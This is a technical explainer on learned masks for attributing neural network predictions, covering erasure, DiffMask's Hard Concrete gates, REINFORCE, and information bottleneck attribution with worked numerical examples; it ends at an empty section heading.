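# Learned masks over inputs and hidden states for explaining model decisions

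## Explaining a prediction by removing parts of the input

A learned mask helps explain why a neural network made a particular prediction. It gives each piece of the input, or each of the network's internal states, a number between 0 and 1, where 0 replaces the piece with something uninformative and 1 leaves it unchanged. Gradient descent, which also trains the network, adjusts these numbers to remove as many pieces as possible while keeping the prediction the same. The remaining pieces are the explanation. Two methods from 2020 established this approach. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) introduced DiffMask, which uses gates that can reach exactly 0. Information bottleneck attribution, by Schulz and colleagues, uses noise instead.

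Learned masks over inputs and hidden states belong to an older and larger family of methods. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) unifies 26 explanation methods that all simulate removing features from a model. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they use the measurements to describe each feature's influence. Most of the difficulties with masks come from this family, so it makes sense to start with plain removal.

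### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Much of the work on masks for text concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention computes, for each position, a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately. The vector that a layer outputs for one token is a hidden state. For n tokens and L layers, De Cao and colleagues write the states as h⁽⁰⁾ to h⁽ᴸ⁾, where h⁽⁰⁾ is the embedded input. BERT, the language model in their experiments, has 12 layers in its base version and 24 in its large one. BERT places a marker at the start of every input, and to classify a sentence, a final small layer converts the marker's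 last hidden state into class probabilities.

Attribution gives each token, or each hidden state, a score for its contribution to a prediction. Scores for tokens and scores for hidden states measure different things, because a hidden state mixes information from several words. A few layers up, the vector at "excellent" also carries information from the rest of the sentence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, suspect that this mixing is why attention weights, which are readily available as scores, make unreliable explanations.

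### Sufficient, necessary, used

Erasure treats a subset of the input as irrelevant if removing it does not affect the prediction. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) deleted words, single dimensions of word vectors and hidden units from trained networks, and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. In a sentiment classifier built on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text in both directions, "masterpiece" had the highest score, 104. A score is negative when the deletion improves the prediction, which is useful for debugging. For example, the review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" has a negative label, and deleting "revelatory" improved the classifier's prediction.

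Suppose an erasure experiment singles out the word "wonderful" in a sentence. People may take this to mean that the word is sufficient, so the output stays the same when everything else is replaced. They may take it to mean that the word is necessary, so removing it changes the output. Or they may conclude that the model used the word, in the sense that it contributed to the computation on the full sentence. The first two claims are about altered inputs, while the third is about the original input.

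An imaginary classifier labels "a wonderful film with an excellent cast" by adding up points for its words. "Wonderful" and "excellent" contribute 3 points each, the other words contribute none, and a total of s gives a positive label with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The full sentence scores 6, which gives a probability of 0.998. Removing "wonderful" lowers the score to 3 and the probability to 0.953, and removing both adjectives lowers the probability to 0.5. So "wonderful" is sufficient for the positive label but not necessary. The classifier still used it, since it supplied half of the full sentence's score.

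A different classifier might read the sentence from the left, stop at the first opinion word and output its polarity. "Excellent" is sufficient here too, because it produces a positive label on its own, but on the full sentence the classifier stops at "wonderful" and never reaches "excellent". Both classifiers output "positive" for every subset that keeps at least one of the adjectives, so comparing labels across all possible deletions wouldn't show which of them used "excellent" on the full sentence. A word can also be necessary without being sufficient. In "not a good film", the word "not" is necessary for a negative label, but alone it hardly justifies one.

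DeYoung and colleagues defined measures of sufficiency and necessity. Let m(x) be the probability of the originally predicted class and r the words that an explanation selects. Sufficiency is m(x) − m(r), where a small value means that r alone supports the prediction. Comprehensiveness, their measure of necessity, is m(x) − m(x without r), where a large value means that the prediction depends on r. For the additive classifier, the explanation "wonderful" gets 0.045 on both, while the pair of adjectives gets 0 on sufficiency and 0.498 on comprehensiveness. The explanation therefore depends on the direction of the search. The smallest subset that preserves the prediction is one adjective, but the smallest subset whose removal destroys it, which is what Li and colleagues searched for in hotel reviews, is both adjectives.

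Sufficient subsets can also be strange. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words from questions, leaving the passage unchanged, for as long as a reading-comprehension model gave the same answer. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. This doesn't show that the model ignored the other words when it had the whole question. De Cao and colleagues call that inference hindsight bias.

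### The cost of trying every subset

Each token is either kept or removed, so n tokens have 2ⁿ subsets, and testing each subset takes one run of the model. A 25-token sentence needs 33,554,432 runs, which would take more than nine hours at a thousand runs per second. A 40-token sentence would take about 35 years. A search that starts with single words can stop early if one of them suffices, but this isn't guaranteed. De Cao and colleagues wanted exact solutions to check their method against, and had to use only sentences of up to 25 words, 54% of their data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found exact search typically feasible for 10 tokens or fewer (at most 1,024 subsets). The movie reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens. Fixing the subset size reduces the search (there are only 53,130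 ways to keep 5 tokens out of 25), but requires knowing the right size in advance.

The cheap way out is leave-one-out. Remove each token in turn and take the drop in the predicted probability as its score:

g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

Removing each of a sentence's n words in turn takes n runs of the model, plus one for the full input. Feng and colleagues reduce this to one forward and one backward pass by using a gradient to approximate how much the model's confidence drops when each word is removed.

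To get a subset instead of a list of scores, they removed the least important word, recomputed the scores, and repeated this, stopping before the prediction changed. A purely greedy procedure can make a bad removal early, so they added beam search, which keeps up to five partly reduced versions at a time. This reduced questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to 2.27 words on average. Beam search is not guaranteed to find the shortest subset, and it requires many passes through the model for every input.

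A more serious problem with leave-one-out is that it underrates redundant evidence. In the additive classifier, each adjective scores only 0.045 because the probability stays high as long as the other one remains. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.498, so the two small scores wrongly suggest that neither word matters. De Cao and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that past a certain point, extra evidence barely changes the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither rock broke it.

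Mueller thinks redundancy is very common among the components inside neural networks. He adds that several causes of one effect will often add up, so that each leaves a small measurable trace, and that no one had yet shown the strict two-rocks case in a large language model. The trace doesn't help much if researchers discard everything below a threshold, as they often do.

Redundancy also makes the scores unstable. Once "wonderful" is removed, the score of "excellent" rises from 0.045 to 0.453. Feng and colleagues observed similar shifts in a real model. In a question about which company won free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed only the word that had been least important.

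### Faithful or merely plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two ways in which an explanation, such as a neat set of words, can be good. It is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might receive such an explanation with a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, believe it reflects how the model reached that prediction, and act on it.

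Human annotations can't show whether an explanation correctly describes a model's computation, because annotators mark the words a person would rely on and have no access to that computation. ERASER supplies such annotations for seven datasets. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people already understood the model, there would be no need for an interpretation. Measuring how well people work with the explanations doesn't show whether they are correct either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and perform better, even though every highlight would be false as an account of the model.

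Judging explanations by their agreement with human ones can penalise a correct explanation. De Cao and colleagues want explanations that reveal a model's deficiencies, which are mostly cases where the model doesn't behave like a person. When Feng and colleagues showed crowd workers reduced questions like "did", the workers' score on SQuAD fell from about 81 to 32. No annotator would accept "did" as the evidence for an answer, but, alarmingly, it is enough for the model. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as erasing the highlighted words and measuring the effect on the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

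### Models that select their own evidence

One way around the problem is to build the selection into the model. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A generator picks words from the text, and an encoder predicts the label from the picked words alone. With zₜ = 1 for a picked word and 0 otherwise, the training cost for a text x with target y is

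‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where the λ₁ term charges for every word and the λ₂ term for every break between picked and unpicked stretches. The picked words, called the rationale, therefore have to be few, connected and enough for the prediction. Nobody tells the generator which words are right. On beer reviews, 96% of the words it picked for a beer's appearance came from sentences that annotators had assigned to appearance, with 14% of the text selected.

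The selection z makes training difficult because the average loss over all possible selections is a sum over 2ⁿ terms, and a choice between 0 and 1 has no useful derivative. Lei and colleagues sampled selections and used REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning estimator that raises the probability of samples with low loss. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the Bernoulli samples with samples from a distribution that produces exact 0s and 1s but still lets gradients through. They could then compute the expected number of selected words directly and steer it to a target. With 7% of the text selected, precision on the palate aspect rose from 80.2% to 89.8%.

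Those precision figures compare the rationales with human annotations, so they measure plausibility. The argument for faithfulness is that the encoder receives only the rationale. This is true, but the generator reads the whole text before choosing the rationale, and its selection process is as opaque as any other network's. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs to be verified.

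Training a generator and an encoder from scratch explains the new model they form, but reveals nothing about the parameters of a sentiment classifier already in service. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) includes as baselines a generator trained jointly with its predictor and another trained against a fixed predictor that has already learned from full texts. Li and colleagues had also kept their sentiment model frozen while a reinforcement-learning policy learned which words to delete. DiffMask also explains a frozen model, but uses the newer gates. Rationale models minimise the prediction error subject to a limit on the number of words, whereas DiffMask minimises the number of words subject to a limit on how far the existing model's output may drift.

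### From search to gradient descent

With a frozen model, the mask itself becomes the thing to optimise. Replace each token vector xᵢ by

x̂ᵢ = zᵢ · xᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) · b

where b is a replacement vector. If every zᵢ is 0 or 1, this is erasure. If zᵢ may take any value in between, the model's output changes smoothly with the mask, and one backward pass gives the slope for all n tokens at once. The gates also move together, which helps with redundancy. In the additive classifier the slope is nearly flat while both adjectives are fully present and gets steeper as both fade, so a descent that shrinks the mask meets resistance before it has lost both.

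Hase and colleagues trace this kind of search to Fong and Vedaldi. In their own test, with a budget of typically 1,000 passes per explanation, gradient search did worse than randomly guessing subsets on all five datasets in their main comparison, for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, it reached a comprehensiveness of 30 points, against 56 for random search. This was one implementation, run from scratch on each input, but it is evidence against the idea that gradients automatically find better subsets. A stronger reason to use gradients is that they can also train a network to output masks for new inputs, so no search is needed at prediction time.

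Unlike deletion, a smooth gate set to 0.1 still passes a faint copy of the word, which later layers can amplify. A word is removed only when its gate is exactly zero.

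## Training on/off gates by gradient descent

Only a gate of exactly zero removes a word, so De Cao and colleagues apply the same penalty to every nonzero gate, whether its value is 1 or 0.001. This is called the L0 penalty. It counts the nonzero gates, whereas the related L1 and L2 penalties sum the gates' absolute values and their squares. Gradient descent can't minimize this count directly because the count has no slope to follow.

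### The objective for one sentence

DiffMask trains a network that outputs gates for any sentence, but the mathematics is easier to follow for a single sentence, where each token simply has a gate of its own. As before, gate zᵢ mixes token vector xᵢ with a replacement vector b, and the model receives the mixture x̂ᵢ. Training adjusts b together with the gates, because a fixed vector of zeros might carry information of its own. If y is the model's output on the original sentence and ŷ its output on the masked one, the problem is

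minimise Σ 1[zᵢ ≠ 0]  subject to  D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ m

where 1[zᵢ ≠ 0] equals 1 for a non-zero gate and 0 otherwise, and m is a limit that the researcher picks. D is a measure of how far the two outputs lie apart. For their BERT models, De Cao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(y ‖ ŷ) = Σ y_c · log(y_c / ŷ_c)

with one term for each class c. It is zero when the two outputs match and grows as the masked sentence takes probability away from the classes that the model originally favoured. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

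They set the limit at 0.5 nats for sentiment classification and 1 nat for question answering. These limits are fairly loose. If the model originally gave its answer a probability of 1, a limit of 0.5 nats allows that probability to fall to e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 0.61, and a limit of 1 nat allows it to fall to about 0.37. So "the same prediction" here means a similar output distribution, and the limit alone doesn't guarantee that the top answer stays the same.

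The additive classifier from the previous section shows what the objective selects. The example sentence, "a wonderful film with an excellent cast", has seven tokens, and each adjective contributes 3 points. Suppose that b contributes no points. Keeping one adjective gives a divergence of 0.039 nats, and keeping neither gives 0.676. With m = 0.5, an empty mask exceeds the limit and a single adjective stays well within it, so the minimum is one non-zero gate. The objective has the same value whether the mask keeps "wonderful" or "excellent".

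### Turning the limit into a price

Gradient descent handles a hard limit badly. De Cao and colleagues therefore use Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique that moves the limit into the cost and multiplies it by a number λ, which can't be negative:

max over λ, min over z and b:  Σ 1[zᵢ ≠ 0] + λ · (D(y ‖ ŷ) − m)

Here λ is the number of gates that one nat of divergence counts for in the objective. In the additive classifier, the objective is 0.176λ for the empty mask and 1 − 0.461λ for the mask with one adjective. The empty mask therefore has the lower objective until λ reaches about 1.57, after which the one-adjective mask does. Keeping the second adjective as well lowers the objective further only once λ passes about 26.

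Nobody has to know these thresholds in advance, because λ is trainable too. Gradient descent lowers the objective with respect to the gates and b, while gradient ascent raises it with respect to λ. The slope with respect to λ is D − m, so λ rises when the change in output exceeds the limit m, which pushes gates to reopen, and falls when the change is below m, which lets more gates close. In the sentiment experiment, the learning rate for λ was 0.1, more than 300 times the rate for the other parameters. A fixed λ would have to be chosen again for each model and dataset, and few people have intuitions about whether a word should be worth, say, 0.64 nats. It is easier to state a limit on the change in output.

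### Two flat functions

There are two places where this cost gives gradient descent nothing to follow.

One obstacle to gradient descent is the count of nonzero gates. If the gate on "film" slides from 1 down to 0.001, the count stays at seven, and it drops to six only when the gate reaches exactly 0. The slope of the count is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so its gradient never pushes a gate towards zero.

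Replacing the count with the sum of the gates (an L1 penalty) would supply a slope, but it would penalize the total size of the gates rather than the number that are open. Suppose that each adjective's points shrink in proportion to its gate. Setting the gates of "wonderful" and "excellent" to 0.5 each gives 3 points and a sum of 1, the same as keeping one adjective and removing the other. The L1 penalty is therefore equal for both masks, while the count is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) draws the same contrast for network weights. An L1 penalty produces zeros by shrinking all the weights, whereas an L0 penalty puts no pressure on the size of those that remain.

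The gate itself is the other flat function. One way to get exactly 0 or 1 from a trainable number γ is to open the gate when γ is positive and close it otherwise. Moving γ from 2 to 2.01 then changes nothing, so the divergence has no slope in γ, even though it has one in z.

Making the gates random solves both problems in principle. Gate i is open with probability πᵢ = σ(γᵢ), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The average number of open gates is then the sum of the πᵢ, which is smooth in γ. The average divergence is also smooth, because the probability of each mask changes smoothly with γ. But it is a sum over all 2ⁿ masks, so computing it exactly takes as much work as exact search, and it has to be estimated from samples.

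Averaging also loosens the limit a little. In the additive classifier, a mask that keeps "wonderful" with probability 0.28 and never keeps anything else is empty in 72% of draws. It still meets the limit because its average divergence is just under 0.5, and its average count of 0.28 is lower than the correct answer's.

### REINFORCE

How should γ change after a sampled mask turns out well or badly? Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a general answer called REINFORCE, the method that Lei and colleagues used for their rationales. It rests on the fact that the derivative of a probability p equals p times the derivative of log p. Applied to the average divergence, this gives

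∇ E[D(z)] = E[D(z) · ∇ log p(z)]

The right-hand side is an average over masks, so we can estimate it by sampling masks. For an on/off gate that is open with probability πᵢ = σ(γᵢ), the derivative of log p with respect to γᵢ is zᵢ − πᵢ, so one mask gives the estimate D(z) · (zᵢ − πᵢ). When the divergence is high, gradient descent lowers γᵢ if the gate was open and raises it if the gate was closed. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true gradient on average, and we can compute it from the model's output without differentiating the model.

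The gradient estimates are noisy because every gate's estimate uses the same number D(z), so it takes many samples to tell which gates affected it. With all gates of the example sentence open half of the time, the true slope of the average divergence for "wonderful" is −0.085, so gradient descent should open that gate. For "a", which contributes nothing, the true slope is 0, but a single-sample estimate has a standard deviation of 0.17, twice the size of the slope for "wonderful". Whenever both adjectives are closed, the estimate for "a" is 0.34 or −0.34, even though "a" has no effect on the divergence.

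Williams describes the common remedy of subtracting a running average of past results, so that each mask is judged relative to what is usual. This leaves the average of the estimate unchanged as long as the running average doesn't depend on the current sample. In the example, subtracting the mean divergence reduces the standard deviation for "a" only from 0.17 to 0.14. Williams could only report a general belief that the subtraction improves performance, because his analysis gave no basis for comparing one choice of average with another.

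*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) explains that unbiased estimates guarantee that the optimisation converges, while low variance allows larger and therefore fewer steps. REINFORCE has the convergence guarantee but needs more steps because of its high variance. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) still describes the estimator as very general, unbiased under suitable conditions, and prone to high variance.

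### Moving the randomness out of the way

The model being explained is a differentiable network, so one backward pass gives the slope of the divergence with respect to each gate. REINFORCE does not use these slopes. Using them requires γ to determine the gate through an ordinary formula instead of through a probability.

*The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) builds on the reparameterization trick. A sample from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ′ can be written as μ + σ′ · Z, where Z is drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has no trainable parameters. All the randomness is in Z, so the sample is differentiable with respect to μ and σ′.

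An on/off gate allows almost the same move. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, and open the gate if log u − log(1 − u) + γ is positive. This happens with probability σ(γ), exactly as before. What remains is a step function, and Maddison and colleagues replace it with a sigmoid:

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + γ) / τ)

As the temperature τ approaches zero, the sigmoid approaches a step function and s approaches an on/off gate. At higher temperatures, s spreads out between 0 and 1. The name "Concrete" is a contraction of "continuous relaxation of discrete".

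Gradients now flow from the divergence through the model to each s and then to each γ. Maddison and colleagues describe these gradients as low in variance but biased with respect to the on/off problem, because training uses soft gates. The soft gates also have the original defect, since a sigmoid approaches 0 but never reaches it.

### Sample, stretch, clip

The Hard Concrete distribution, which Louizos and colleagues designed to remove weights from neural networks, repairs this with two more operations. The sample s lies between 0 and 1. Stretch it so that it covers a wider interval, from l to r, with l below 0. Then clip whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

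s̄ = s · (r − l) + l
z = min(1, max(0, s̄))

All the probability that the stretch pushes below zero collapses onto exactly 0. The part in between remains continuous, so it passes gradients.

DiffMask uses τ = 0.2, l = −0.2 and r = 1.0. With γ = 0, some draws of u come out as follows:

| u | s after sampling | s̄ after stretching | z after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.014 | −0.183 | 0 |
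| 0.45 | 0.268 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| 0.60 | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| 0.90 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The gate value in the last row is rounded from about 0.99998. Because the stretched interval ends at 1.0, DiffMask's gates can equal 0 but never 1. De Cao and colleagues chose this deliberately, since they only need to distinguish zero from non-zero. Louizos and colleagues stretched from −0.1 to 1.1, so that both exact 0 and exact 1 have non-zero probability, and used a temperature of 2/3. At γ = 0, their settings put only about 17% of draws at exactly 0, 17% at exactly 1 and the rest in between. With DiffMask's lower temperature, 42% of draws are exactly 0, 38% are above 0.9, and only the remaining 20% are ambiguous.

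The expected count now has a simple formula. A gate is non-zero when s exceeds 0.2/1.2, or one sixth. Undoing the sigmoid, this means that (log u − log(1 − u) + γ)/0.2 exceeds log(1/5), which is −1.61. So log u − log(1 − u) has to exceed −γ − 0.32, and the probability of that is

P(z ≠ 0) = σ(γ + 0.32)

The probability that a gate is nonzero is 0.995 at γ = 5, 0.58 at γ = 0 and 0.16 at γ = −2. The L0 penalty for the sentence is the sum of these probabilities over its gates, so it can be computed without sampling. Each probability has a nonzero slope at every γ, so gradient descent on the penalty always pushes every γ down.

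De Cao and colleagues start the bias in γ at 5, so nearly every gate is open at first. They call this fundamental for good convergence, because at that stage the method hasn't learned what to mask. The penalty's slope there is only 0.005, against 0.24 at γ = 0, so gates don't close quickly. But recovering from a mistake gets harder as γ falls. When clipping sets a gate to 0, the gate passes no gradient from the divergence in that draw, so at γ = −2 the divergence can push it to reopen in only about one draw in six. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that clipping makes gradients sparse, but they don't expect problems, because networks full of rectified linear units, which also output exact zeros, train well enough.

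The DiffMask paper almost certainly misprints the formula for the stretch. De Cao and colleagues give it as s · (l − r) + r, with the ends of the interval swapped, so s = 0 gives 1 and s = 1 gives −0.2. A higher γ would then make a gate more likely to close, and at the starting value of 5 only about 1% of the gates would be non-zero. But they describe a positive γ as pushing the gate towards 1, and a starting value of 5 as keeping almost everything. Louizos and colleagues give the formula as s(ζ − γ) + γ, where γ is instead the lower end of the interval and ζ the upper end. *ConSA* (2026), which uses Hard Concrete gates to choose between full and sliding-window attention for each attention head in a language model, has the same formula as Louizos and colleagues and the same starting value of 5 as DiffMask.

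### Why a small gate isn't a closed one

When zᵢ = 0, the model receives b at position i no matter which word was there, so swapping "wonderful" for "terrible" changes no later computation if the other gates stay fixed. When zᵢ = 0.01, the two sentences still produce slightly different vectors at that position, and a transformer may enlarge the difference because its layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size. If b is zero, a vector and a copy of it at 1% strength are practically the same after that step.

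For this reason De Cao and colleagues use the probability that a token's gate is non-zero as its importance score, rather than the gate's average size. A token whose gate always stays around 0.05 would look unimportant by average size, but it scores 1 because its information might reach the model every time. A token with a score near 0 was absent in nearly all the draws in which the output stayed within the limit.

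One training step for the sentence therefore runs like this. Draw a u for every token, compute the gates, mix each token with b, and run the frozen model on the result. Compute the cost

Σ σ(γᵢ + 0.32) + λ · (D(y ‖ ŷ) − m)

and send its gradient back through the model, whose own parameters don't change, to every γᵢ and to b. Then adjust λ.

Hard Concrete gates worked well for pruning, the purpose for which Louizos and colleagues invented them. On handwritten digits, the gates reduced a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 units to 219 inputs and hidden layers of 214 and 100 units, with an error rate of 1.4%. All the weights leaving a unit shared one gate, so that the whole unit could be removed at once, much as DiffMask has a single gate for all 768 numbers in a BERT token vector. Pruning is easier to test than explanation, because one can check directly whether a pruned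 network still classifies digits, whereas a mask may preserve the output without being the smallest one that does.

### How close this comes to exact search

To find out how often the method reaches the smallest mask, De Cao and colleagues compared it with exhaustive search on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They used a small classifier with a single recurrent layer, limited the test to the sentences of up to 25 words on which exhaustive search was feasible, and optimised the gates for each sentence from scratch. Because no network has to generalise from one sentence to another, this tests only how well the relaxation optimises. For comparison, they also optimised the same kind of masks using REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline.

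| | Hard Concrete gates | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences where the method found an optimal mask | 32.7% | 8.8% |
| Precision against exact search | 81.3% | 74.7% |
| Recall against exact search | 85.9% | 80.8% |
| F1 | 80.8% | 73.6% |
| Share of tokens kept | 30.6% | 33.1% |

Precision is the share of the method's kept tokens that exact search also keeps, recall is the share of exact search's kept tokens that the method also keeps, and F1 combines the two. De Cao and colleagues report an F1 of 75% for REINFORCE in their running text but 73.57% in their detailed results. Hard Concrete gates reach the optimum almost four times as often as REINFORCE while keeping slightly fewer tokens. This is decent evidence that the benefit of the gradient's low variance outweighs its bias.

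It's weaker evidence that the method solves the search problem, because two thirds of the masks are not optimal, even on short sentences and a small model, where the search should be easiest. Recall is higher than precision, which suggests that the typical error is an extra word rather than a missing one. The token-level scores may also be too harsh. If "wonderful" and "excellent" are equally good answers and exact search returns one, a method that returns the other gets no credit unless the scoring allows for ties.

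De Cao and colleagues didn't test beam search or random search here. Random search later beat gradient search in experiments by Hase and colleagues. Hard Concrete gates clearly beat REINFORCE, but we don't yet know whether they beat low-compute search on a single input.

### Complaints about the gates, and some substitutes

Most recent criticism of Hard Concrete gates comes from people who prune language models. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists two drawbacks. First, training uses random masks while the finished model needs a fixed one. The randomness slows training, and the mismatch can shift the sparsity away from its target and hurt performance. Second, the gates confine the mask to a nearly binary range, which may rule out good solutions.

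The second complaint hardly applies to explanation, where the goal is a nearly binary mask. The first applies in part. DiffMask reports probabilities, so it doesn't require choosing a single mask, but someone who wants a definite list of words has to pick a cut-off, and that list may never have come up during training. Louizos and colleagues give a formula for a fixed gate, which leaves out the noise and applies the stretch and the clip to σ(γ). With DiffMask's settings, the fixed gate at γ = −1 is 0.12, so the word is partly kept, although random draws would have removed it two times out of three. The safe course is to rerun the model on the chosen words, with the others fully replaced, and check the divergence.

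Gates can also stay strictly on or off throughout training, with only the gradient approximated. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes masks that use the step function in the forward pass and substitute the slope of a sigmoid in the backward pass, with a loss that includes the number of kept components. A closed gate therefore blocks its component completely at every point in training. The gradient estimates are again biased, and Louizos and colleagues gave this bias as their reason for avoiding this family of estimators.

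In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) replace the L0 penalty, arguing that the penalty and its gradient estimators require heavy tuning and make training unstable. At every step, they draw a random budget of components and fit a soft top-k mask to it. One training run therefore ranks all the components, whereas a run with a given λ would yield a single subset.

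## Noise gates and importance measured in bits

Unless a Hard Concrete gate is exactly 0, later layers can amplify what it lets through. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA), introduced for image classifiers in *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020), avoids this problem by adding noise as the signal fades. A value at 1% strength under noise at 99% strength stays hidden because a layer that rescales the mixture amplifies the noise too. The noise also lets IBA measure in bits how much a partly open gate passes on, whereas DiffMask only counts the gates that aren't closed.

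### Mixing a layer with noise

A convolutional image classifier turns a picture into a grid of locations, each with several hundred numbers (one per channel) that describe that part of the picture. IBA works on the grid at one layer. Each number R, or feature, gets a gate λ between 0 and 1, and the later layers receive

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

instead of R. Here ε is random noise with the same mean μ and variance σ² as the feature itself, which Schulz and colleagues estimate from data. A gate of 1 passes the feature unchanged, and a gate of 0 replaces it with a random value of typical size. They match the noise to the feature because the later layers have already learned to work with inputs of that size. The match is exact only for a closed gate. At λ = 0.5, signal and noise each contribute a quarter of the original variance, so Z varies only half as much as R.

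To find the gates, they minimise

L = L_CE + β · L_I

L_CE is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a chosen target class when it runs on Z. L_I estimates how much information about R gets through the gates, and β sets how heavily that information is penalized. Gates therefore close on features that aren't needed to predict the target class. The idea of keeping only the information that predicts a label predates IBA and is called the "information bottleneck". Earlier uses built the bottleneck into a network during training, while Schulz and colleagues insert it into a trained network and leave the weights unchanged.

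### Why the information term is an upper bound

The mutual information between R and Z measures how much Z reveals about R. It equals

I(R; Z) = E_R[ KL( P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z) ) ]

where KL is the same divergence that DiffMask uses to compare outputs and E_R is an average over the values of R. P(Z|R) is the distribution of Z when R is known, so all its spread comes from the noise. P(Z) is the distribution of Z across all images, and nobody can compute it, because that would require an integral over every possible feature map.

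Schulz and colleagues replace P(Z) with a simple distribution Q(Z), a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² for each feature, independent of all the others. To see what this does to the result, split the logarithm inside the divergence:

ln [p(z|r) / p(z)] = ln [p(z|r) / q(z)] − ln [p(z) / q(z)]

Averaging both sides over r and z gives

I(R; Z) = E_R[ KL( P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z) ) ] − KL( P(Z) ‖ Q(Z) )

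The first term on the right is L_I. A KL divergence is never negative, so L_I is at least as large as the mutual information, however badly Q fits.

Suppose that a single feature R follows a normal distribution and the gate is 0.5 for every image. Signal and noise are then equally strong, so the true mutual information is ½ · log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, while L_I is 0.64 bits. The 0.14-bit difference is the divergence between the real distribution of Z and Q, which has twice the variance.

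The gap grows when features repeat each other. If two features always have the same value and each has its own noise, the pair passes on 0.79 bits, but L_I treats them as separate and gives 1.28. Neighbouring features in an image network overlap a lot, so the total for a whole layer can be far too high. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020), which applies IBA to BERT, makes the same independence assumption and accepts it for the same reason, that it can only cause an overestimate.

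### The price of one feature

Both distributions in L_I are normal. Given R, the mixture Z has mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ, while Q has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The KL divergence between them is

−ln(1 − λ) + ½ [ (1 − λ)² + λ²(R − μ)²/σ² − 1 ]

in nats, and dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts it to bits. For a gate of 0.5 and a feature one standard deviation from its mean, this is 0.693 + ½(0.25 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.443 nats, or 0.64 bits. The table gives the price in bits for other cases.

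| Gate λ | Feature at its mean | One standard deviation away | Three standard deviations away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 7.87 |
| 0.99 | 5.92 | 6.63 | 12.29 |

A feature at its mean still transmits some bits through a half-open gate, because the gate's output clusters more tightly than pure noise, which gives the later layers evidence that the feature was near its mean. Unusual values transmit more bits because they stand out against the noise.

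The information penalty goes to infinity as λ approaches 1, whereas the L0 penalty is the same for every open gate, so the two methods treat redundant evidence differently. In the earlier additive classifier, "wonderful" and "excellent" each contribute 3 points. Suppose that each word is one feature, one standard deviation from its mean, and that noise contributes no points on average. Passing both words with λ = 0.5 gives 3 points on average and adds a penalty of 1.28 bits. Passing one word with λ = 0.99 and removing the other gives about the same score but adds a penalty of 6.6 bits. The L0 penalty is lower for the single word. IBA may spread the evidence over both words, depending on β and on how much the extra noise hurts the prediction. Its heatmap would then show both adjectives faintly, where DiffMask would keep one.

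### Ten steps on ten noisy copies

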